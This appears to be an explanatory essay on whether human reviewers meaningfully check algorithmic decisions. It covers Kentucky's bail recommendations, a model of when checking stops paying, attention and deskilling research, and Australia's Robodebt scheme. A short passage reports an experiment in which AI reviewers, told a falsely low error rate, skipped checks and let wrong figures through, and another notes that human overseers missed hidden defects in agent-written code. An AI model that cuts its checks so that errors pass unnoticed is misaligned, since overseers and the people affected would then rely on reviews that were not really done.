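When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a court employee interviews the person and phones a judge within 24 hours of the person's arrival at the jail. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant can go home without paying, must pay first, or has to stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a defendant who spent 83 days in jail before his trial in 2018 because he couldn't pay $7,500.

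Kentucky has used some form of risk score since 1976. The version used from March 2011 was a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, much simpler than most of today's AI. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges could hear the risk level over the phone, but not the point total.

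In June 2011 a new law recommended release without payment for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the risk scoring stayed the same. Judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law therefore created a very light, one-sided duty to explain rather than a full decision default, because a judge still had to decide before any defendant was released.

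The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the reform judges had released only about a third without payment. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a recommendation matching the judges' earlier practice would have covered only scores below 4, instead of scores below 14. The legislature chose the higher cut-off because it wanted fewer people in jail, not because the risk scores required it.

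### Separating the recommendation from the score

Most agencies introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which changed people's decisions. Kentucky introduced the prediction first, so judges could already find out a defendant's risk level before the state added a recommendation. If a recommendation works only by telling judges that risk level, adding one should not have changed their decisions.

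Albright compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Someone with 13 points and someone with 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 was recommended for release. Judges released people just below the cut-off without payment 12.7 percentage points more often than people just above it.

The recommendation does not account for all of that gap. Judges also heard "moderate" for a score of 13 and "high" for a score of 14, and defendants who scored 14 were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences already existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the new gap leaves 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released without payment, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

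Another complication is that the law required judges to hear the risk level, which some might previously have ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap at that boundary was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it. If judges who hadn't used the labels would have responded to them like everyone else, this implies that judges were using them in about 80% of cases before the reform.

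The rest is arithmetic. Call the effect of the recommendation *R*, the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high" *L*, and the effect of the difference in felony convictions *F*. In percentage points:

- after the reform, *R* + *L* + *F* = 12.7
- before the reform, 0.8*L* + *F* = 6.5
- so *R* + 0.2*L* = 6.2

Neither *L* nor *F* should be negative, since a lower risk label and a shorter criminal record shouldn't make judges harsher. So *L* can be at most about 8.1 points, and *R* must be between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This range for *R* gives Albright's main result, that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

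The range understates the uncertainty. It allows for uncertainty about how judges used the labels but not for chance variation in the data, and Albright had less than three months of decisions from before the reform. The 80% figure is also an estimate.

A simpler check supports the result. Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these defendants were low risk, so the "low" label should have added no new information. But release without payment rose in this group from 66% by about 15 percentage points.

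There is other evidence that recommendations influence judges. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) of cases where someone miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Judges' sentences shifted with these mistakes, whether the recommendation was too high or too low. Similarly, releases fell after the US immigration detention agency stopped its software from recommending release, although the software's predictions changed at the same time.

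### Who takes the blame

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. A judge who wants to avoid criticism has a reason to be harsh, because everyone can see the mistake if she releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if she keeps someone in jail who would have behaved well. After the reform, Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

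The same reasoning suggests that leniency is riskier for officials when it goes against a harsh recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a deadly crime. Critics complained partly that the amount didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

This explanation is plausible, but the Kentucky data don't establish it. Albright tested two theories, that recommendations give judges information and that recommendations change the consequences of a mistake. The results are strong evidence against the first as a full explanation. But judges might also have become more lenient because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because release had become their starting point. Saving effort seems a less likely motive, since giving a reason such as "flight risk" takes about a second. In another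 version of the abstract, Albright says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which is easier to reconcile with these alternatives.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon after the vote. This would fit with judges using recommendations to protect themselves. But judges tend to be harsher before elections anyway, and here the recommendation was the harsh option, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

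### Why most judges still disagreed

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) studied the same reform and assessed it much less favorably. They found that the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without payment, overruling the recommendation about two thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, while others almost never did.

This doesn't contradict Albright. The override rate shows how far judges were from the recommendation, while Albright measured how far they moved towards it. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, Albright found that release without payment rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. In a hundred such cases, then, judges would have released 31 people without payment before the reform and 46 after it. The recommendation would have changed 15 decisions, and judges would still have rejected it in the other 54. (The two studies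 cover different sets of cases, so their figures don't match exactly.)

Officials can reject most of a system's recommendations and still accept some that they would have rejected if the system had given them the information without a recommendation. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that the recommendations had little influence. A department could overlook this if it defends its human review by pointing out that staff often disagree with the software.

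The reform had much less effect on who went home than on the decisions judges recorded. Organ donation defaults also changed recorded decisions more than outcomes. Stevenson and Doleac report that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial, with or without payment, rose only from 63% to 67%. Within a couple of years, the share was lower than before the reform. The increase was probably small because many of the people whom judges excused from paying would have found the money anyway.

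Virginia's experience was even more disappointing for reformers. Its judges received a risk score intended to identify the quarter of non-violent offenders least likely to reoffend, so that these offenders could avoid prison or jail. Stevenson and Doleac found that the share of eligible offenders who avoided prison or jail went from 34% to 33% after the state adopted the tool statewide.

### When a default improves decisions

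Officials' judgement can be distorted even before a default is introduced. Kentucky judges were supposed to set the lowest bail that would protect the public and bring the defendant back to court, but they had good reason to fear being too lenient, because that was the kind of mistake people would notice. The recommendation countered this existing pressure to set higher bail.

Bail decisions also seem to have had room for improvement. Albright cites Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who estimated that letting an algorithm decide could reduce the number of people in jail by 42% without increasing crime. Even a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and McKay notes that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. If judges were jailing many people unnecessarily, a default that made them more lenient did some good, even if they followed it partly to protect themselves.

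Albright measured how judges' decisions changed, not whether more defendants went on to miss court or commit crimes, so the study doesn't show whether Kentucky's reform was good overall. The reform may also have benefited some groups more than others. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the state's risk tool increased racial disparities in pretrial release. That could happen if judges followed the recommendation more readily for white defendants, a form of selective adherence.

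The Kentucky result doesn't carry over neatly to a benefits office that presets refusals. In both settings, one kind of mistake is easier to see than the other. An auditor may find a payment that an official should have refused, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may give up. Kentucky's recommendation encouraged release, so if it led judges to release the wrong people, somebody would eventually notice. A preset refusal encourages the choice whose mistakes stay hidden. It might change fewer decisions if officials already lean towards refusing, but the department would find it much harder to tell which of those changes were wrong.

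## Why would a reviewer who is free to disagree stop checking?

A reviewer may stop checking because the software is usually right. If it errs in 2% of cases, an official who reads every file carefully will almost always find nothing wrong. A heavy workload or fading skill gives her even less reason to keep reading. If she stops, her office may still make fewer mistakes than it did before it had the software.

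### When a check is worth the time

A simple illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows how a reviewer can stop checking without being lazy or trusting the machine blindly. The system errs with probability *p*. A check takes the reviewer *c* minutes and finds an existing error with probability *d*. She would give up to *B* minutes of her own time to correct an error, whether from conscience, pride or fear of a complaint. If she overrides the system, she spends *k* minutes explaining why.

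She spends *c* minutes on every file she checks, but gains *B* − *k* only if there is an error and she finds it. Checking therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × (*B* − *k*) > *c*

Suppose a reviewer finds 70% of errors when she checks and values each correction at an hour of her time. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases and she doesn't have to explain her overrides, a check is worth up to 0.1 × 0.7 × 60 = 4.2 minutes. If each override requires a 20-minute explanation, that falls to 2.8 minutes. At an error rate of 2%, a check is worth up to about 50 seconds without the explanation and 34 seconds with it.

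| System's error rate | Longest worthwhile check, no explanation | Longest worthwhile check, 20-minute explanation | Value of a correction that would justify a 5-minute check, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 min | 2.8 min | 71 min |
| 5% | 2.1 min | 1.4 min | 143 min |
| 2% | 0.84 min | 0.56 min | 357 min |
| 0.5% | 0.21 min | 0.14 min | 1,429 min |

Requiring an official to explain overrides but not agreement does more damage when she cares less about the error. If she would spend at most 10 minutes to correct a wrongful refusal and the explanation takes 20, she would let the refusal stand even if she had already noticed the mistake.

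*B* is also the value of a correction to the official, not to the claimant. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) builds a similar model but counts the time a missed error takes from whoever has to deal with it, which is ten hours in the main example. If the official gave those ten hours full weight, a five-minute check would be worthwhile until the system's error rate fell to about 1.2%. If she values a correction at one hour, the check stops being worthwhile at about 12%. She may value a correction even less if accepting a recommendation shifts the blame to someone else, as Albright suggests happened in Kentucky.

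In this model, better software can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose that a check takes two minutes, the official has time to check everything, and she doesn't have to explain overrides. If the software errs in 10% of cases, she checks every file, and 3% of decisions are still wrong. If the supplier then cuts the software's error rate to 4%, a check is worth only 1.68 minutes to her, so she stops checking, and 4% of decisions are wrong. Claimants gain only once the software's error rate falls below 3%. This result depends on checking being all or nothing. In Lijo's model, reviewers can shorten their checks gradually, and better software leaves the share of wrong results unchanged until even a short check is no longer worth the time.

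### Paying people to stay alert

If rare errors make checking less worthwhile, an employer could try to raise the reward for finding them. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep workers making an effort rises without limit as errors become rarer. When pay is simply proportional to accuracy, the minimum grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the minimum by ten. The last column of the table follows the same rule. More elaborate schemes based on accuracy might slow this growth.

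The theorem assumes that workers care only about money and effort, and that they know how often the AI is wrong. Civil servants don't usually earn a bonus for each correct decision, so most of *B* has to come from professional pride and a sense of duty. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, a summary of related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The worry is reasonable, but a model of incentives can't measure how strong those norms are.

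Evidence that people behave like this is mixed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that explanations may often fail to reduce over-reliance because they don't make checking easier. In an online experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people judging whether statements were true made less effort when the AI was confident. But this made little difference to the quality of their own judgement, and overall they gave the AI's advice too little weight. These participants had no backlog and earned money for being right, so officials might cut back on effort more.

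How carefully an official checks depends on the error rate she believes, which may not be the true one. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers checking figures in AI-written briefs. When the prompt understated the drafting system's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. The reviewers were language models with explicit instructions about costs, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. Still, an official could easily come to underestimate the error rate too. Once she checks fewer files, she finds fewer errors, and she may conclude that the software has improved.

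### Rare errors are harder to spot

The model treats *d* as fixed, but people get worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) varied how often targets appeared in a search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

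Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from missing what they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 positive and 50 negative mammograms into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than in that session.

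*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people could tell them from other items about as well as when they were common, but wanted stronger evidence before reporting one. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The shift toward wanting stronger evidence may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

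The shift was also larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Officials seldom get such feedback, so these experiments may overstate the problem in a benefits office. But the problem doesn't disappear without feedback. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people more than 1,400 searches each for a letter T among Ls and never told them whether they were right. People whose searches contained a T 10% of the time missed it more often than those whose searches contained one half the time. Mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in most of the analyses, though Dewis and colleagues think that rarity probably has some direct effect too. If so, an official could open every file and look at every payslip while thinking about something else, and her computer's log would look the same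 as if she had been paying attention.

Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. These experiments also tested only whether people spot a shape, not whether they notice that software has applied the wrong rule to someone's income. Long runs of correct recommendations seem likely to dull attention in both tasks.

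Even an attentive reviewer may look in the wrong place. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants tested the code and looked at its results, but none of their checks produced the evidence that could have revealed a hidden defect. An official who checks a refusal letter only against the AI's case summary is in a similar position.

If the rarity of errors cuts the official's chance of finding one from 70% to 50%, the longest worthwhile check at a 2% error rate falls from 50 seconds to 36.

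### How much time the office allows

So far the official has chosen how long to spend on each file, but offices set targets. In the 300-file day described earlier, half an hour of breaks would leave her 420 minutes, or 1.4 minutes per file. That is more than she would choose to spend in the model at a 2% error rate, but much less than it takes to read a complicated file.

Those 300 files will contain about 6 errors. If she picks a tenth of the files at random, examines them properly, and approves the rest unread, the 30 she reads will contain 0.6 errors on average. She will find 0.42 of those, or about one every two and a half days. At ten minutes a file, she does nearly 12 hours of reading for each mistake she corrects. Skimming all 300 files would work better if the mistakes were obvious, such as an extra zero in someone's income, but not if finding them meant reading the whole file.

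Research on time pressure is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies suggesting that hurried people rely more on a machine's advice. Caruso and colleagues, however, found no significant evidence that time limits worsened the rare-target effect. They note that experiments with strict deadlines often use simpler images, and those deadlines were only seconds long. Such experiments can't show what happens when a reviewer has 84 seconds for a forty-page file. That allows about two seconds per page, which is probably a better guide to how much the reviewer can check than the psychological research.

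Staff cuts made in anticipation of savings from AI would leave even less time to check its output. Starmer's government committed to reducing public sector running costs by 15% by the end of the decade, and the chancellor suggested that savings could cut headcount by 10,000. Otto and Donaghy (2026), in *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, report both figures and argue that cutting posts before automation works properly can overwhelm the remaining staff. They surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a union for public service managers and professionals, which supported the research. One respondent said that staff were "stretched so thin no-one is able to do their jobs properly". The survey is evidence that staff are under pressure, but it didn't measure how carefully anyone checked AI output. Most respondents (62%) thought AI would improve how their department served the public.

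In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, went further and called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports Rojas's remark as one about AI tasks in general and quotes nothing from him about benefit decisions. The safeguards he described come from IT and security: he wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and to run alone only on well-analysed networks under continuous monitoring. The remark is therefore not evidence that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about farmers or food aid, but the staff shortage he described could just as easily affect those decisions.

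### Losing the skill to check

An official who rarely assesses a claim from scratch may get worse at it. The best evidence comes from medicine, and it conflicts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of those done without AI.

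That is a large drop for so short a period, and AI may not be the whole cause. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors found such polyps in more patients while using AI, and their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their rate before. With so few doctors, a moderate loss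 remains possible, since the results for the experienced group are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise.

Benefits officials may lose more skill than these doctors, who carried out the whole examination themselves even with the AI switched on. An official who only approves recommendations no longer gathers the evidence or works out the entitlement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automated systems weakens the abilities that good oversight needs. Theirs is a position paper that draws mostly on research into other kinds of work.

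In the model, lost skill lowers *d* and raises *c*. For example, an official might need three minutes for a check and find 70% of the errors made by software that errs in 10% of cases. Checking is worthwhile for her because a check is worth up to 4.2 minutes. If after a few years she needs four minutes and finds only half the errors, a check is worth 3 minutes and is no longer worthwhile, although the software still errs just as often. When she stops checking, she gets even less practice.

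### Fewer mistakes with less checking

A supporter of the mandates could accept all of this and still defend them. Suppose that officials working alone would have made mistakes in 24 of the same 300 files, or 8%. With the software and a reviewer who examines a tenth of the files, about 5.6 mistakes remain. That removes more than three quarters of the mistakes, even though the review is mostly a formality. Claimants might reasonably prefer this to a careful official who is wrong four times as often.

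The supporter could then ask why the office needs the reviewer at all, since she corrects less than half an error a day. Findings by Agarwal and colleagues lend this doubt some support. When their AI was confident, people who saw its advice were less accurate than the AI alone. The most accurate policy let the AI decide those cases and left the uncertain ones to people. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with a leading model from mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would barely outperform the AI alone.

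This argument is strong where it applies, but a department can use it only if it knows both error rates. Researchers can check in a database whether a statement is true, but most departments have no such record for their claims.

A low average error rate can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose the software makes no errors on steady wages but misjudges earnings that change from week to week. Of the 300 claimants, 15 have irregular incomes, and all 6 errors fall on them, so 40% of that group receive a wrong decision. If the officials' mistakes had been spread evenly, only about one of the 15 would have received one. The other 285 claimants are better off than before, and the department can accurately report that errors have fallen by three quarters.

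Leaving high-confidence cases to the software wouldn't necessarily help these 15 people. An AI's confidence can be accurate across all claims as a whole but far too high for one unusual group. The software would then decide that group's claims without an official ever seeing the files.

The same concentration makes the errors much easier to catch if the official knows where to look. At an error rate of 40%, checking one of these files is worth up to 16.8 minutes of her time. If she read all 15 at ten minutes each, she would spend two and a half hours and catch an average of 4.2 of the 6 errors, ten times as many as she caught by reading 30 files at random. But somebody first has to notice that the software goes wrong on irregular incomes. At her old rate of one correction every two and a half days, she would need about a week to find three such mistakes, and she might well think they were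 chance.

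## What happened to human checking in Australia's Robodebt scheme?

The Australian government removed most human checking to save money. Before 2015, officers investigated about 20,000 suspicious welfare files a year, and could demand payroll details from employers before claiming that anyone owed money. Under Robodebt, the government sent as many as 20,000 letters a week and claimed debts from people who could not disprove its figures. The method was unlawful, and officials kept using it for years after government lawyers first warned against it.

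The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published the fullest account. Its overview, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the scheme worked and how it continued despite many warnings.

### How the scheme produced a debt

In Australia a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight. The tax office, however, held only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. Robodebt turned these totals into fortnightly incomes by *income averaging*, which means assuming that someone earned the same amount in every fortnight of a period. It worked in five steps:

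1. Software compared the income an employer had reported to the tax office with the income the person had reported to the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits.
2. If the two differed, the department told the person to go online and explain why.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given.
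4. In any fortnight where the average was higher than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software assumed that the department had paid too much.
5. The department demanded the total back, and could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she has no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights.

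| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnightly income, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Fortnightly income, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Correct fortnightly benefit, January to June | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

With the penalty, the department would demand $6,435 from someone who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

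Averaging would have produced the right answer if her employer had given the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to name the tax year. Logging on to confirm that she had earned $26,000 would not have helped her either. Although the figure was correct, the system would have treated her confirmation as agreement and averaged the figure without warning her.

The human services department had good reason to know that averaging was unreliable. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff had worked out manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure includes small differences as well as large ones, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the debts were entirely false.

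### What the officers used to do

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt, but a mismatch was only a reason to investigate. Officers took the files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment, read them and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the difference, they required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. They seldom used averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed that it reflected their earnings.

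Robodebt kept the matching but dropped the investigation by officers, leaving recipients to do that work with fewer means of doing it. An officer could legally compel an employer to hand over pay records, but a former employee could only ask, and some employers had gone out of business. The debts went back as far as five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

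Officials could defend all this by saying that the way they calculated debts had not changed. In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (July 2017), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the federal government, distinguished between the calculation, which was the same as before, and the information used in it, which was not. The officers' main contribution had been finding out what people actually earned, which software could not do from a yearly total.

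The department planned to examine 866,857 mismatches from three tax years. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, that would have taken officers about 43 years, so the department could not meet its target if officers investigated every case. It could have investigated fewer cases, and the Royal Commission thought that officers had probably already recovered most of the money from those years because they had chosen the files with the largest discrepancies.

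Robodebt also worked like a decision default, except that the recipient, rather than an official, had to act to stop it. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients didn't respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than it had assumed when it estimated the savings. A manager in the department stopped a briefing on the pilot from reaching its head. By late January 2017, the department had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

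These figures are poor evidence for the default effect, though. Many recipients had moved house or no longer checked their government inbox, and may never have seen a letter. Others read the letter but didn't understand what they had to do.

### Bringing people back

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts. The finding applies to the online phase, which began in 2016. Staff took part in Robodebt before and after that phase, and the unlawful debts continued.

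From July 2015, while the department was still building the online system, its staff handled cases manually. They applied the new rule that tax data was enough to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, this manual programme greatly increased the use of averaging.

In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. She then raised her concerns with more senior managers, and in January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. Taylor was attentive and did not trust the software too much, but she had no power to change the rule she had to apply.

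Other staff had doubts too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director expressed reservations about the lack of testing as early as 2014, and that anonymous public servants described feeling silenced. The Royal Commission cautioned that the staff who gave evidence may not have been typical.

After bad publicity in the summer of 2016–17, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system could use averaging to calculate a debt. Despite this apparent return to human review, the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts over the next three financial years. An official who confirmed that a recipient hadn't sent any payslips and then applied the average had followed the procedure correctly but still produced an unlawful debt.

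The changes may have spared some people a debt. About 20% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to no debt, compared with about 48% under the version that replaced the online system in 2017. However, the minister changed several things at once, and for six months the department also stopped averaging the incomes of people who hadn't completed their reviews. So the manual step may have had little to do with the improvement.

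### Warnings from outside the compliance team

Lawyers and tribunal members examined the method itself, and most of them reached the same conclusion.

| When | Who | What they concluded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law | Averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 left out averaging and said no new law was needed |
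| March 2017 | A member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Averaged income could not prove a debt | The human services department neither appealed nor stopped averaging |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a private law firm | The law did not allow officials to determine benefits by averaging tax data | The social services department left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors | There was no legal basis for one claimant's averaged debt | Officials tried to end the case without a ruling and sought more advice |
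| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | Averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The tribunal came closest to meaningful human review. Its members were independent, could look at the evidence and could set debts aside, which they did in a number of cases. But few recipients could benefit. To appeal, a recipient had to work out how the department had calculated the debt, which its letters did not explain. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other claimants and their lawyers couldn't rely on them. The department corrected the debts of the people who won but kept averaging other recipients' incomes.

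The department argued in its defence that tribunal members did not all agree. That would have been a good reason to appeal and get a clear answer, but its own lawyers had advised that it had no grounds to appeal the March 2017 decision.

Officials also argued that they used averaging only as a "last resort", after giving people the chance to correct the figures. This argument has some merit, because a large gap between two records of someone's income is a fair reason to ask questions, and an agency can't let people escape a genuine debt by ignoring its letters. But a recipient's silence doesn't show how much they earned in a particular fortnight, and the officers' old power to question employers had existed for this situation.

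The scheme also survived an outside investigation. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, Glenn (2017), then the acting Ombudsman, criticised how the department had introduced the online system but accepted that it produced accurate debts from the available information. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that Robodebt was lawful. The Royal Commission concluded that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, including by giving a false explanation of why the 2014 legal advice no longer applied.

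The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the social services department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015. It referred no one for prosecution because the two officials' key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

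### The courts, the refunds and the bill

Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt in the hope of ending her case. Amato's case ended that November with a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income did not establish her debt. The same month, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. It closed the scheme in June 2020 and began refunding people.

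In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) puts the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme, and was confident there had been other such deaths.

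People affected by the scheme brought a class action in November 2019, and the government first settled it for about $112 million on top of the refunds. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that some officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was lawful. Two members of the class sought to appeal, and in June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement with up to $475 million in additional compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered. People who had repaid unlawful debts can take a fixed $1,750, or try to prove larger losses and wait longer. The Department of Social Services says in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* that payments should start before the end of 2026. Beach's judgment gives February 2027 as the estimated completion date for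 the fixed payments and July 2028 for the rest.

Even before the second settlement, the scheme had lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion. By the Royal Commission's estimate, Robodebt saved $406 million and cost $971 million to run and unwind, a net loss of $565 million. Part of the cost came from rehiring, because so many recipients needed help that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff.

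### How far the lesson reaches

Robodebt applied fixed rules and could not learn from its mistakes, so it was not an AI system in the usual sense. The New Daily's *Department withheld robodebt advice* (2023) reports that Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner who studied the scheme for the Royal Commission, found no artificial intelligence in it. A better model might have detected that people who claim benefits for half the year have often worked in the other half. But finding out what a particular person earned in a particular fortnight would still have required asking somebody.

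The case therefore provides little evidence about whether officials trust advanced software too much. In the online phase, hardly any officials were in a position to trust or distrust the result. Staff who did handle cases were following a rule that required them to use the average. Nobody tested what they would have done if they had been free to reject the average, though Taylor's complaints suggest that at least some would have rejected it. More attentive staff would not have fixed Robodebt, because its central fault was the rule.

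Robodebt is strong evidence of how an institution can remove human review without forbidding it. The government budgeted for savings that depended on keeping staff out of most cases, and it did so before the pilot showed that most people would not respond. After that, restoring the old checks meant asking ministers to give up the expected savings.

The case also shows that reviewers need a way to challenge the system as well as individual decisions. Taylor could report a fault and the tribunal could cancel a debt, but neither could stop the system from repeating the error. The Royal Commission recommended that the benefits agency consult frontline staff when designing programmes and give them a proper way to report problems. It also called for independent experts to be able to examine the rules behind automated decisions, and for a consistent law on automation, which the government has since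 taken up.

A defender of default-on AI mandates could fairly reply that most of them involve neither an unlawful formula nor officials who mislead an ombudsman. Robodebt is not evidence of how often a lawful, reasonably accurate system would lead to the same neglect. But the features that kept it going, such as a savings target and a rule that silence counts against the claimant, could exist in a lawful scheme. That scheme's mistakes would be harder to stop, because no court would declare the whole method invalid.

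### Staff who remain but cannot decide

Two later Australian systems raise a different problem, because people still take part in the process but have limited discretion. One of them, the Targeted Compliance Framework, automates much of the work of penalising jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their benefits. For human review to be meaningful, someone needs to be able to consider a jobseeker's reasons before the money stops. If software suspends a man's payment because he missed an appointment while in hospital, an official may restore it later, but the man goes without money in the meantime.

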